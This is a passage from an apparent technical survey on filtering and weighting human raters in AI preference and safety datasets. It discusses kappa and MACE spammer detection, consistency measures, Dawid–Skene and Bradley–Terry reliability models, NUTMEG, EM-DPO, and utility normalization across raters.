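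Suppose a strict but careful rater and several others judge ten conversations as safe or unsafe. On each of six conversations, 80% of the others choose "safe". On each of the remaining four, 70% choose "unsafe". The strict rater marks those four as unsafe, and also three of the six that most of the others consider safe.

| Rater | Average agreement with another rater | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority every time | 76% | 0.50 |
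| Always clicks "safe" | 60% | 0 |
| Strict but careful | 58% | 0.22 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |

A filter based on raw agreement with other raters first removes the rater who answers at random, then the strict rater. It keeps the rater who always clicks "safe" because "safe" is the most common answer.

Kappa corrects for how often each rater uses each answer, so a rater who always gives the same answer scores 0 and is removed before the strict rater. Once both clickers are gone, the strict rater has the lowest kappa, so further filtering removes people who disagree for a reason. This would explain why filtering by kappa helped on DICES at first and then did harm.

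Fleisig and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated spammers. All three methods worked well on spammers who answered at random, but much worse on those who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE identified this second group perfectly in DICES but failed on the survey, where one answer was the most common for most questions. MACE treated that answer as correct, so it rated these spammers as highly competent.

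CrowdTruth and kappa failed to identify the constant clickers in both datasets. Kappa's failure is surprising, given the zero in the table. It may have happened because two raters who always click the same answer as each other have a kappa of 0/0, so their scores depend on how the software handles an undefined value.

The finding that detectable spammers are those who always give the same rating is partly circular. Aroyo and colleagues identified their 19 spammers by hand, and their criteria included giving every conversation the same label and working suspiciously fast. A slow rater who clicked at random could therefore have passed as honest. Huang and colleagues identified spammers from their written answers to open questions, which are separate evidence from their ratings. None of the three methods found the spammers in that dataset reliably. The two datasets better support the simpler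 conclusion that ratings alone are often not enough to identify careless raters.

The most common answer can also be the worse one. In DICES, a safety expert disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for a sample with about half of the conversations labeled unsafe. If the expert labeled exactly half unsafe, the majority labeled only 24% unsafe. A rater who always chose "safe" would then have agreed with the majority on 76% of conversations, compared with 66% for a rater who always agreed with the expert.

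### Who left the DICES pool?

Aroyo and colleagues report the make-up of their rater pool before and after removing the 19 raters, so readers can work out who was removed.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
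| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X or older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The researchers recruited almost equal numbers of men and women, but after the removals 55% of the remaining raters were women. A gap this large between two groups would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, but with this many groups to compare, one such gap is not strong evidence of a pattern. The counts also don't show whether more of the men were careless or whether the speed criterion removed careful men who worked fast.

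### Removing people who contradict themselves

A different kind of filter checks whether a rater's answers are consistent with each other. It would keep someone with unusual but settled views and remove someone who answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues measured this consistency in several ways, some much more convincing than others.

A search of PRISM, the dataset of scores for chatbot answers, found 683 pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, but only 65 of those involved identical answers. In nearly all the others, the person had scored two different answers to the same prompt, and different answers can deserve different scores.

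The strictest comparison, which also required the same chatbot, left the 44 repeats described in the first section. The researchers attributed 25 of these to people having no opinion and 14 to people forming a judgment on the spot. For example, one person gave the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54 at different times. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader notices. Dropping that rater would remove someone who was torn rather than someone who had no opinion.

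For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no exact repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

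Even these pairs are imperfect tests. The average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so many raters either reacted to the wording or saw a real difference. Another pair was about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5% of raters gave its two prompts very different scores. But both prompts averaged about 6 for harm, which left little room for a large gap.

For their main analysis of PluriHarms, the researchers used a less direct measure. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated:

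inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on one theme more alike than prompts in general, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences. Raters with lower ratios also gave higher harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65). The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their inconsistency does not average out.

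However, prompts on the same theme vary in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues started from prompts on risky topics, had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected the 150 prompts from this collection. One of the examples they gave the model ranges from asking how a lock works to asking how to pick one quickly without leaving a trace. A careful rater might score those two prompts 5 and 90, and would then have a higher inconsistency ratio than someone who scored everything about locks 90. The ratio may therefore partly measure how closely people read, and the "inconsistent" raters may give lower averages because they recognize the harmless versions.

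### Could the top of the scale explain the correlation?

Harsh raters could look consistent only because their scores have little room to vary near 100. The inconsistency ratio partly corrects for this because it divides by that rater's overall variance. If the end of the scale compressed all of a rater's scores by the same factor, the ratio would not change.

In practice the compression is uneven. Suppose two people see the same differences between ten prompts, but the second rates each prompt 40 points more harshly and cannot give a score above 100.

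| | Scores on a severe theme | Ratio | Scores on a mild theme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.27 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.27 |
| Harsh rater | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.69 |

The limit makes the harsh rater look perfectly consistent on the severe theme. It also reduces that rater's overall variance, which makes them look less consistent on the mild theme. The harsh rater's average ratio is 0.35, slightly higher than the lenient rater's 0.27. So a ceiling effect could produce or hide part of the correlation of −0.65, depending on how many themes lie near the top of the scale for harsh raters. Recalculating the correlation without the prompts that a rater scored close to 0 or 100 would partly check for this. Repeating prompts from the middle of the scale would be a better check, because it would also avoid the problem of prompts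 that differ in harm.

### How much does removing inconsistent raters change?

Two figures in the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper appear to overstate the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. According to the abstract, filtering shifts average harm ratings by more than 13 points and flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

In the body of the paper, the gap between the more consistent and less consistent raters is 13.19 points. If the two groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

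To count the flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, splitting scores at 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% is close to the combined total of 28 prompts, but that total includes verdicts that changed when the researchers left out the *consistent* raters. Filtering probably changed the verdict on closer to one prompt in nine than one in five.

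Li and colleagues also chose prompts to provoke disagreement, drawing 64% of them from the three middle levels of intended harm. Verdicts on borderline prompts change easily, so the same filter would probably change fewer verdicts in a dataset of clearer cases.

### Does the filter remove particular groups?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether a rater's background predicts the inconsistency ratio. Among 97 of the PluriHarms raters, they found no statistically significant effect of race, gender, sexuality, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content online or any of three psychological scores. Background also mattered little in PRISM. Screening people by background would therefore not find the inconsistent raters, and dropping inconsistent raters would probably change the mix of backgrounds little. However, with only 97 raters, the PluriHarms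 test could have missed small effects, or larger ones in small groups.

Despite this result, the filter may still remove minority views. In PluriHarms, raters' inconsistency was almost unrelated to their background but strongly related to their opinions. Dropping the less consistent half would remove many of the most permissive raters, whatever their age or race.

Raters' traits only weakly predict their ratings in this dataset. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic content online gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from differences between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

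Demographic categories can also miss relevant experience. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which people with ties to Chicago communities interpreted images from gang-related tweets very differently from graduate students in social work who had trained for the task. People with such ties are rare on general crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote will usually override them, as Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. A filter based on agreement could also remove all their other ratings.

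The demographic data may also be unreliable. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of workers said they answer questions about age untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. PluriHarms recruited its raters through a different platform, Prolific, but if those raters also misreported their demographics, any real link between background and inconsistency would look weaker than it is.

### Disagreeing with others or with oneself

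Fleisig and colleagues warn that filtering discards minority judgments, while Ghafouri and colleagues warn that without filtering, models learn from answers that express no preference. Both can be right because the warnings concern different raters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite an older distinction between random variation, which is unavoidable when people label things, and systematic disagreement, which depends on the item or the person. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by asking the same person the same question twice, but not by comparing raters with each other.

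| | Usually agrees with others | Often disagrees with others |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats their own answers | Typical careful rater, or someone who always clicks the commonest answer | Careful rater with unusual values, someone who misread the instructions, or someone who always clicks a rare answer |
| Often changes their own answers | Careful rater who is torn over close cases | Random clicker, or someone with no opinion |

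An agreement filter removes the people in the right-hand column, and a consistency filter removes those in the bottom row. Removing only people who fail both tests would keep those who consistently disagree with the majority, as well as those who are inconsistent on close cases but otherwise agree with the majority. Neither filter removes someone who always clicks the most common answer.

Some answers that reflect no preference can be removed without excluding any raters. Of the 44 PRISM repeats, 18 involved generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks, and the researchers classified all of these as cases of having no opinion. They put 7 of the 8 factual exchanges in the same category, but none of the 18 that involved taste, values or a specific task. This pattern partly reflects their method, since they used the content to judge whether someone could plausibly have an opinion. Even so,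 their suggestion to leave generic exchanges out of preference data makes sense, because it removes empty answers from all raters equally and discards few minority views.

Contested prompts are harder to filter, because people are more likely to hold unusual views on them and to change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving inconsistent answers less weight instead of dropping them. This discards less, but it still reduces the influence of people who are genuinely undecided.

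### What other checks can settle

Repeating items is the most direct way to test whether a rater has a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Suppose the answers are yes or no and raters must match their earlier answers on at least 14 of 20 repeats. About 6% of raters who answer by coin toss would pass, and about 9% of raters who normally give the same answer 80% of the time would fail.

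Many raters judge too few items for such a test. At a repeat rate of 8%, a person needs to judge 250 items to produce 20 repeats. Even the most active PRISM rater in Raj's analysis gave 144 scores, which would yield about 12 repeats. Repeats also can't identify someone who always clicks the same answer, since their repeated answers always match.

Attention checks, which are questions with known answers, can catch raters who always click the same option, if the correct option varies. The checks need answers that no honest person would dispute. Otherwise they test agreement with the researchers, as OpenAI's screening tests did. Passing an attention check shows that a rater was reading, but not that they had an opinion about the harder items.

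Response times are fairly independent of opinion, but workers can manipulate them. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of workers spend the extra time on other things when a task has a minimum time, and 22.4% reported that a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. The researchers advise against rejecting work because of its timing unless the speed is humanly impossible. Aroyo and colleagues instead compared each rater's times with the group's median, which is more likely to penalize people who read quickly.

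Huang and colleagues used written answers to help recognize spammers whose ratings looked normal. They expected this method to work less well as language models improved, and cited an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers had already used such models for a summarization task.

None of these checks can detect a careful rater who understands the question differently from everyone else. To find such raters, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. Builders can also keep the ratings they exclude and record why they excluded them. Fleisig and colleagues contacted the creators of several other datasets and learned that the answers of raters labeled as spammers no longer existed, so nobody can check whether those raters were spammers or dissenters.

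## How do models that estimate each rater's reliability divide influence?

A developer can estimate how reliable each rater is and give their judgments more or less weight, instead of simply keeping or dropping them. This is circular, because measuring reliability requires the right answers, which are hard to work out without knowing which raters to trust. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Many later latent-variable rater models build on theirs.

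### How Dawid–Skene turns answers into weighted votes

For comparisons, the Dawid–Skene model assumes that one output in every pair is truly better. Each rater has an error table, which gives the chance of each answer for each possible truth:

e_w[k, c] = chance that rater w answers k when the truth is c

The fitting method, expectation–maximization (EM), alternates between two steps, as Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a tool that combines crowd workers' answers, explains. The E-step estimates the truth for each pair from the answers and the current error tables:

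P(truth is c) ∝ p_c · product of e_w[answer of w, c] over everyone who judged the pair

Here p_c is the share of pairs for which c is the truth, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The M-step then updates each error table:

e_w[k, c] = (sum of P(truth is c) over pairs where w answered k) / (sum of P(truth is c) over all pairs w judged)

It also sets p_c to the average of P(truth is c) over all pairs. EM can start from the share of votes for each answer, and then repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

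Suppose both answers are equally likely at the outset, and a rater reports the truth with the same probability q whichever output is better. A vote for the first output then multiplies the odds in its favor by q / (1 − q). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of

log(q / (1 − q))

A rater with an estimated reliability of 90% has a weight of 2.20. Five raters at 60% have a weight of 0.41 each and 2.03 together, so the one rater narrowly outvotes the five, and the model gives that rater's choice a 54% chance of being right. The weight rises steeply as reliability approaches 100%, reaching 4.60 at 99%, more than twice the weight at 90%. It is zero at 50% reliability and negative below that.

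If a rater's error rates differ for the two answers, their votes for those answers have different weights. Suppose a rater tends to pick whichever output comes first, choosing it on 95% of pairs where it is better and on 60% of pairs where it is worse. Their vote has a weight of 0.46 when they choose the first output and 2.08 when they choose the second.

The table of invented ratings shows how the estimates build on each other. If we convert the ratings to comparisons, raters 1 and 4 prefer A to B, and raters 2 and 3 prefer B to A. Everyone except rater 3 prefers A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. With one reliability per rater, EM gives the following results.

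| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of raters 1 and 4 | 75% | 87% | 100% |
| Reliability of rater 2 | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Reliability of rater 3 | 58% | 45% | 33% |
| Chance that A is better than B | 68% | 95% | 100% |

The vote on A and B is a tie, but the model rates A as certainly better. B loses because rater 3, one of the two raters who preferred B, disagreed with everyone else about A and C.

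### MACE separates trying from spamming

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, replaced the error table with a simple account of careless work. On each item, a rater tries with probability θ and then always reports the truth. Otherwise the rater is spamming and picks an answer out of habit, choosing answer k with probability ξ_k whatever the truth is. A vote for k multiplies the odds in its favor by

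[θ + (1 − θ) · ξ_k] / [(1 − θ) · ξ_k]

If MACE estimates that a rater tries half the time and otherwise clicks the first output on 90% of pairs, their vote for the first output multiplies its odds of being the correct choice by 2.1, and a vote for the second multiplies its odds by 11. This multiplier can never fall below 1, so MACE can reduce a rater's influence to nothing but can't treat their vote for one output as evidence for the other.

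Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers, such as deciding which of two events came first. Its trust estimates correlated with raters' true accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement with other raters. The labels improved much less because most raters were already accurate. MACE labeled 93%, 94% and 99% of items correctly, while a plain majority vote labeled 90%, 93% and 99% correctly.

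Leaving out the 10% of items MACE was least certain about raised the first two figures to 95% and 97%. In preference data, the same step would remove many of the items where people want different things.

Hovy and colleagues also got MACE's best trust estimates by assuming in advance that most people either try almost every time or hardly ever try. That assumption may suit online piecework with right answers, but it poorly describes a careful rater who is torn over close cases.

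### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid–Skene and MACE estimate each rater's reliability from items that several people have judged. If only one person judges each pair, a developer can still compare each rater's choices with the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone's choices. There are two common ways to do this. In the formulas below, the gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B.

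- Crowd-BT: P(rater prefers A to B) = q · σ(gap) + (1 − q) · σ(−gap)
- Signed trust: P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α · gap)

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced Crowd-BT, in which a Bradley–Terry model generates a choice and each rater has their own probability q of reporting it rather than the opposite choice. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) represents trust with a parameter α that can be positive, zero or negative. α works like the slope that Lamparth and colleagues fitted for clinicians, except that their slope was always positive.

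The two formulas differ in how much influence they give a choice that disagrees with the reward model. Suppose the model already favors A by some gap, and a rater chooses B. The table shows how strongly that choice pushes the gap back toward B, measured by the slope of the training loss.

| Current gap in favor of A | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, q = 0.9 | Signed trust, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
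| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

In the ordinary model, a more surprising choice changes the rewards more. Crowd-BT also allows for the possibility that the rater reported the wrong answer, which it treats as more likely the more surprising the choice is. Even a trusted rater therefore has little influence when the existing rewards strongly favor the opposite choice. This protects the rewards from accidental clicks, but it also makes it harder for one person to correct a mistake that most raters share.

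### When trust turns negative

If a rater's α is below zero, the reward model fits their choice of B over A by raising the reward of A, so it learns the opposite of what the rater preferred. The same happens in Crowd-BT when q is below 50%, and in a Dawid–Skene vote with a negative weight. Like the reversed labels in Skywork-Reward-V2, this recovers useful information from a saboteur who always picks the worse output, but it also counts a sincere dissenter's choices as votes for the outputs they rejected.

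Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, trained reward models with signed trust on comparisons from simulated raters. The training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. It changes a rater's trust in proportion to

Σ [y − σ(α · gap)] · gap

where y is 1 if the rater chose the first output and 0 otherwise. Trust rises when someone's choices match the current rewards and falls when they don't. The researchers also gave low-trust raters less weight in the reward model's loss, so a rater's pull grows roughly with the square of their trust. Someone with half the highest trust has about a quarter of the pull.

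Fitting the data cannot determine which side is right, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues resolved this by starting with equal trust in all raters and a reward of zero for all outputs, which makes the first update close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The larger group of raters therefore determines the direction of the rewards, and the trust values then reinforce it.

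The researchers ran each mixture of four raters 200 times and counted how often the learned rewards had the same direction as the true rewards. "Reversed" raters chose according to the opposite of the true rewards.

| Simulated raters | Starting from zero rewards | Starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

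With three reliable raters and one reversed one, the method gave the reliable raters an average trust of about 0.84 and the reversed rater about −0.84. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it trusted the reversed raters and gave the reliable one negative trust. In a test with ten raters, covering all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, reversed and random raters, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the two groups were equal in size, and it failed when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones. Random raters had little effect, so the method would fail with three reliable raters, four reversed ones and three random ones.

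Hosseini and colleagues present these results as a test of robustness to sabotage, but a simulated saboteur makes the same choices as a sincere person with opposite values, so the two are indistinguishable. The second row of the table could equally describe three people who like long answers and one who likes short ones. The method would then use the choices of the person who likes short answers as evidence for long ones.

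Few real raters are likely to be exact opposites of the majority, since even people with different values usually agree that a coherent answer beats gibberish. Only one of Raj's slopes for PRISM was negative, although shrinkage may have pulled others above zero. Hosseini and colleagues also simulated partial disagreement, which is more common. A rater who reversed the true preference at random a quarter or half of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it. The model gives such a rater much less influence but doesn't reverse their choices.

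A developer can rule out reversal by keeping trust from going below zero. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe two such models for language-model preference data. In one, a rater chooses at random on some share of pairs, which is mathematically the same as Crowd-BT with q at or above 50%. In the other, trust lies between 0 and 1. These limits discard the information in a saboteur's choices, but that seems a minor drawback unless the developer has separate evidence of sabotage.

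Hosseini and colleagues also used their rewards to train simulated robots. Two other methods, RE-PO and RGPO, apply estimated reliability to language models, and a later section covers their results.

### A consistent minority looks unreliable

All these models assume one true answer, or one shared set of rewards. Suppose a large majority and a small minority of raters want different things on some pairs, and everyone reports their own group's preference 95% of the time. If the model treats the majority's preference as the true answer, it will estimate that majority raters are 95% reliable and give them a weight of 2.94. Minority raters are equally careful, but their weight depends on how often the groups disagree.

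| Share of pairs on which the groups disagree | Estimated reliability of minority raters | Weight of their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 |

When the groups disagree on 30% of pairs, a minority rater's vote counts about a quarter as much as a majority rater's. This lower weight applies to every pair, including the 70% on which the groups agree and the minority rater's judgment is just as good.

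Weighting also removes an accidental protection that minorities have under plain voting. If three minority raters and one majority rater judge the same contested pair, the minority wins a plain vote three to one. With the weights in the table's second row, the three minority raters have a combined weight of 2.26 and lose to the single majority rater.

### Raters with few judgments

Reliability estimates are also noisy for people who have judged only a few pairs. In the invented ratings table, raters 1 and 4 reached 100% after three comparisons, which gives their votes infinite weight. Even if the developer knew the right answers, ten judgments from a rater who is truly 75% reliable would typically give an estimate between 61% and 89%, and therefore a vote weight between 0.46 and 2.06.

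A rater who is right 75% of the time has a 10% chance of getting at most two of five judgments right, and for a rater who is right 60% of the time, the chance is 32%. Their estimated reliability would then be 40% or less, and a model that allows negative weights would count their votes in reverse.

The usual remedy is to add some imaginary judgments to each rater's record, which works like the shrinkage described earlier. A rater who got four out of four right has an estimated reliability of 100%. Adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one lowers it to 83%, which gives a weight of 1.61. Hovy and colleagues did something similar in MACE but added only a small fraction of a judgment.

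### NUTMEG gives each group its own truth

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by assuming a separate true label for each group of raters on each item. Raters report their own group's label when they are trying and, as in MACE, answer out of habit when they are spamming. NUTMEG can therefore attribute disagreement to the group if its members agree with each other, and to the individual if they don't.

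The researchers tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible answers and received five labels. The researchers varied how often the groups disagreed and how often individuals spammed. As group disagreement increased, MACE, Dawid–Skene and majority voting became steadily worse at recovering the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG stayed accurate for both groups. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25% reduced NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by 4.22% on average.

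NUTMEG's estimates of how often each rater was trying had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues warn that someone who relies on a model that assumes a single truth could mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones. However, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did.

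Accuracy on the minority's labels depends heavily on the minority's size. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and raters spammed 10% of the time. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's true labels when it made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were too few to reach that accuracy when it made up 10%.

Most of this difference probably comes from items that no minority rater sees. With five raters per item, a 30% minority is absent from about 17% of items and a 10% minority from 59%. Each item would need about 17 raters in total for the 10% minority to be absent as rarely as the 30% minority is with five. The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because copying the majority's true labels would be right for 80% of items. Recruiting more people from the small group, or deliberately assigning them to items, would help more than collecting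 extra labels at random.

Ivey and colleagues then trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. They tested how well each classifier predicted the spread of answers from new raters in each group. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels worked better than training on MACE's labels, majority votes or individual ratings. For offensiveness, the results did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that opinions on offensiveness in this dataset did not vary systematically between the groups.

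NUTMEG needs to know which group each rater belongs to, and background may be the wrong basis for grouping. In PluriHarms, for example, raters' traits explained very little of the variation in their ratings. NUTMEG treats a rater who disagrees with their demographic group the way MACE treats a minority rater, by attributing the disagreement to spamming.

### Finding types of rater without group labels

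A mixture model infers the groups from the choices themselves. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combined this idea with direct preference optimization in a method called EM-DPO. It assumes a fixed number of rater types and trains a separate policy for each one. The E-step estimates the chance that a person belongs to type k:

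γ_k = η_k · P_k(person's choices) / Σ η_j · P_j(person's choices)

Here η_k is the share of people who belong to type k, P_k is the probability that this type would make all of the person's choices, and the sum covers every type. The M-step updates the shares and retrains each type's policy, weighting each of the person's choices by γ_k.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and each choice a person makes has a probability of 0.8 under the first type and 0.4 under the second. After one choice, the odds are 2 to 1, so two-thirds of the person's weight goes to the first type. After three choices, the odds are 8 to 1 and the share is 89%. Being unusual doesn't reduce a person's total weight, because each person's shares add up to one. People who judge more pairs still have more influence, because every choice adds to the loss.

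A mixture can only find types that leave traces in the data, however, and single comparisons may leave none. Chidambaram and colleagues give the proof that Raheja and Pochhi cite. Suppose half of all raters have one set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite. For any pair of outputs, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first is

0.5 · σ(gap) + 0.5 · σ(−gap) = 0.5

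The result is the same whether a population has strong tastes, weak tastes or no preference at all. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish these populations.

Asking people to pick the best of three outputs can solve the problem. The invented example below uses a long, a medium and a short answer, and compares two populations of raters. One population is indifferent to length. In the other, half the raters add 3 to the reward for each step up in length, and half subtract 3.

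| | Everyone indifferent | Half prefer long, half prefer short |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer in any pair | 50% | 50% |
| Pick the long answer out of three | 33% | 48% |
| Pick the medium answer out of three | 33% | 5% |
| Pick the short answer out of three | 33% | 48% |

The divided population can be identified because hardly anyone in it likes the medium answer best. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 economics theorem that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to recover the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires an unlimited number of people, outputs that vary enough, and tastes unrelated to which outputs a person sees. Their version also assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style.

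They tested the idea on three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. After training on choices between two options, the best policy for each of the opposed types predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of that type's preferences, little better than chance. Training on choices among three options raised both to 58.4%, but accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training on a large dataset with known types gave 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. Three-way choices therefore made the hidden types somewhat easier to find, but accuracy stayed well below the level reached when the types were known.

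### Using several judgments from the same person

Collecting more comparisons from each person and recording who made them can also reveal hidden types. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons completely identify one person's tastes, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward. A realistic reward model could therefore require an impractical number of comparisons from each rater.

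A less ambitious aim is to measure how much people differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods can't reliably estimate even the variance of people's preferences from anonymous comparisons. Two judgments from each person are enough if the dataset records which judgments came from the same person.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider anonymous raters who split evenly over a single pair of outputs. The raters may all be choosing at random, they may belong to two camps with settled and opposite views, or they may all have wanted to answer "neither" on a form that didn't allow it. Their choices look the same in all three cases, but a developer might want to average out random answers, train separate models for settled camps, and collect better information if the raters wanted to answer "neither".

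An option to answer "neither" identifies the third case. To separate the other two, the developer can ask the same people again and compare two rates of disagreement:

lasting disagreement = 2 · (rate between different raters − rate between one rater's two answers)

The result ranges from 0, when people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, to 1, when raters split evenly between the two answers and never change their own. For example, if different raters disagree about a pair 50% of the time, lasting disagreement is 0 when people also contradict themselves 50% of the time, and 0.8 when they do so only 10% of the time. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference, so a rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem more settled than they are.

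## Is there a neutral way to give every rater equal weight?

Models that estimate reliability are designed to give raters unequal influence. A developer who wants to count everyone equally instead must first decide what to equalize, and people's preferences alone don't determine that.

### Why preferences don't supply a unit

Suppose a rater prefers output A to B and B to C. We offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If the rater finds the two equally attractive when p is 0.7, B lies 70% of the way from C to A on a utility scale, which expresses the strength of the rater's preferences in numbers. Enough questions like this would place every output on the scale. But the rater's choices don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so a scale that runs from 0 for C to 1 for A fits them as well as one that runs from 20 to 500.

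When we add up several raters' utilities, moving the zero of one rater's scale changes every output's total by the same amount, so the ranking of outputs stays the same. Changing the scale's unit can alter the ranking. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total.

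According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers often cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to support adding people's utilities, including in AI alignment. The theorem shows that if a group ranks gambles as consistently as its members do and never goes against a unanimous preference, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) explains that the theorem leaves the weights open. A group could give extra weight to people with unusual preferences, to protect minorities, or almost no weight to people with "bad taste". Doubling someone's weight also has the same effect as doubling their utilities, so "equal weights" is undefined until someone chooses the units for each person's utility.

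### What each rule equalizes

The table applies four rules to the invented ratings from the first section.

| Rule | What counts the same for every rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | One point on the scale | 65 | 54 | 39.25 |
| Range normalization | The distance from worst output to best | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Variance normalization (z-scores) | The standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.55 | −0.88 |
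| Rank counting | One place in the ranking | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Range normalization sets each rater's worst output to 0 and best to 1. The last row shows how many pairwise comparisons each output wins across the four raters. Only the raw mean puts A first. The raw mean is a reasonable choice if the instructions give each score a fixed meaning and raters follow them.

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule satisfying weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. Börgers and Choo derive the same rule from simpler conditions, one of which is that the relative importance of two people depends only on those two people's preferences. Reliability models violate this condition because a rater's weight depends on how well they agree with everyone else.

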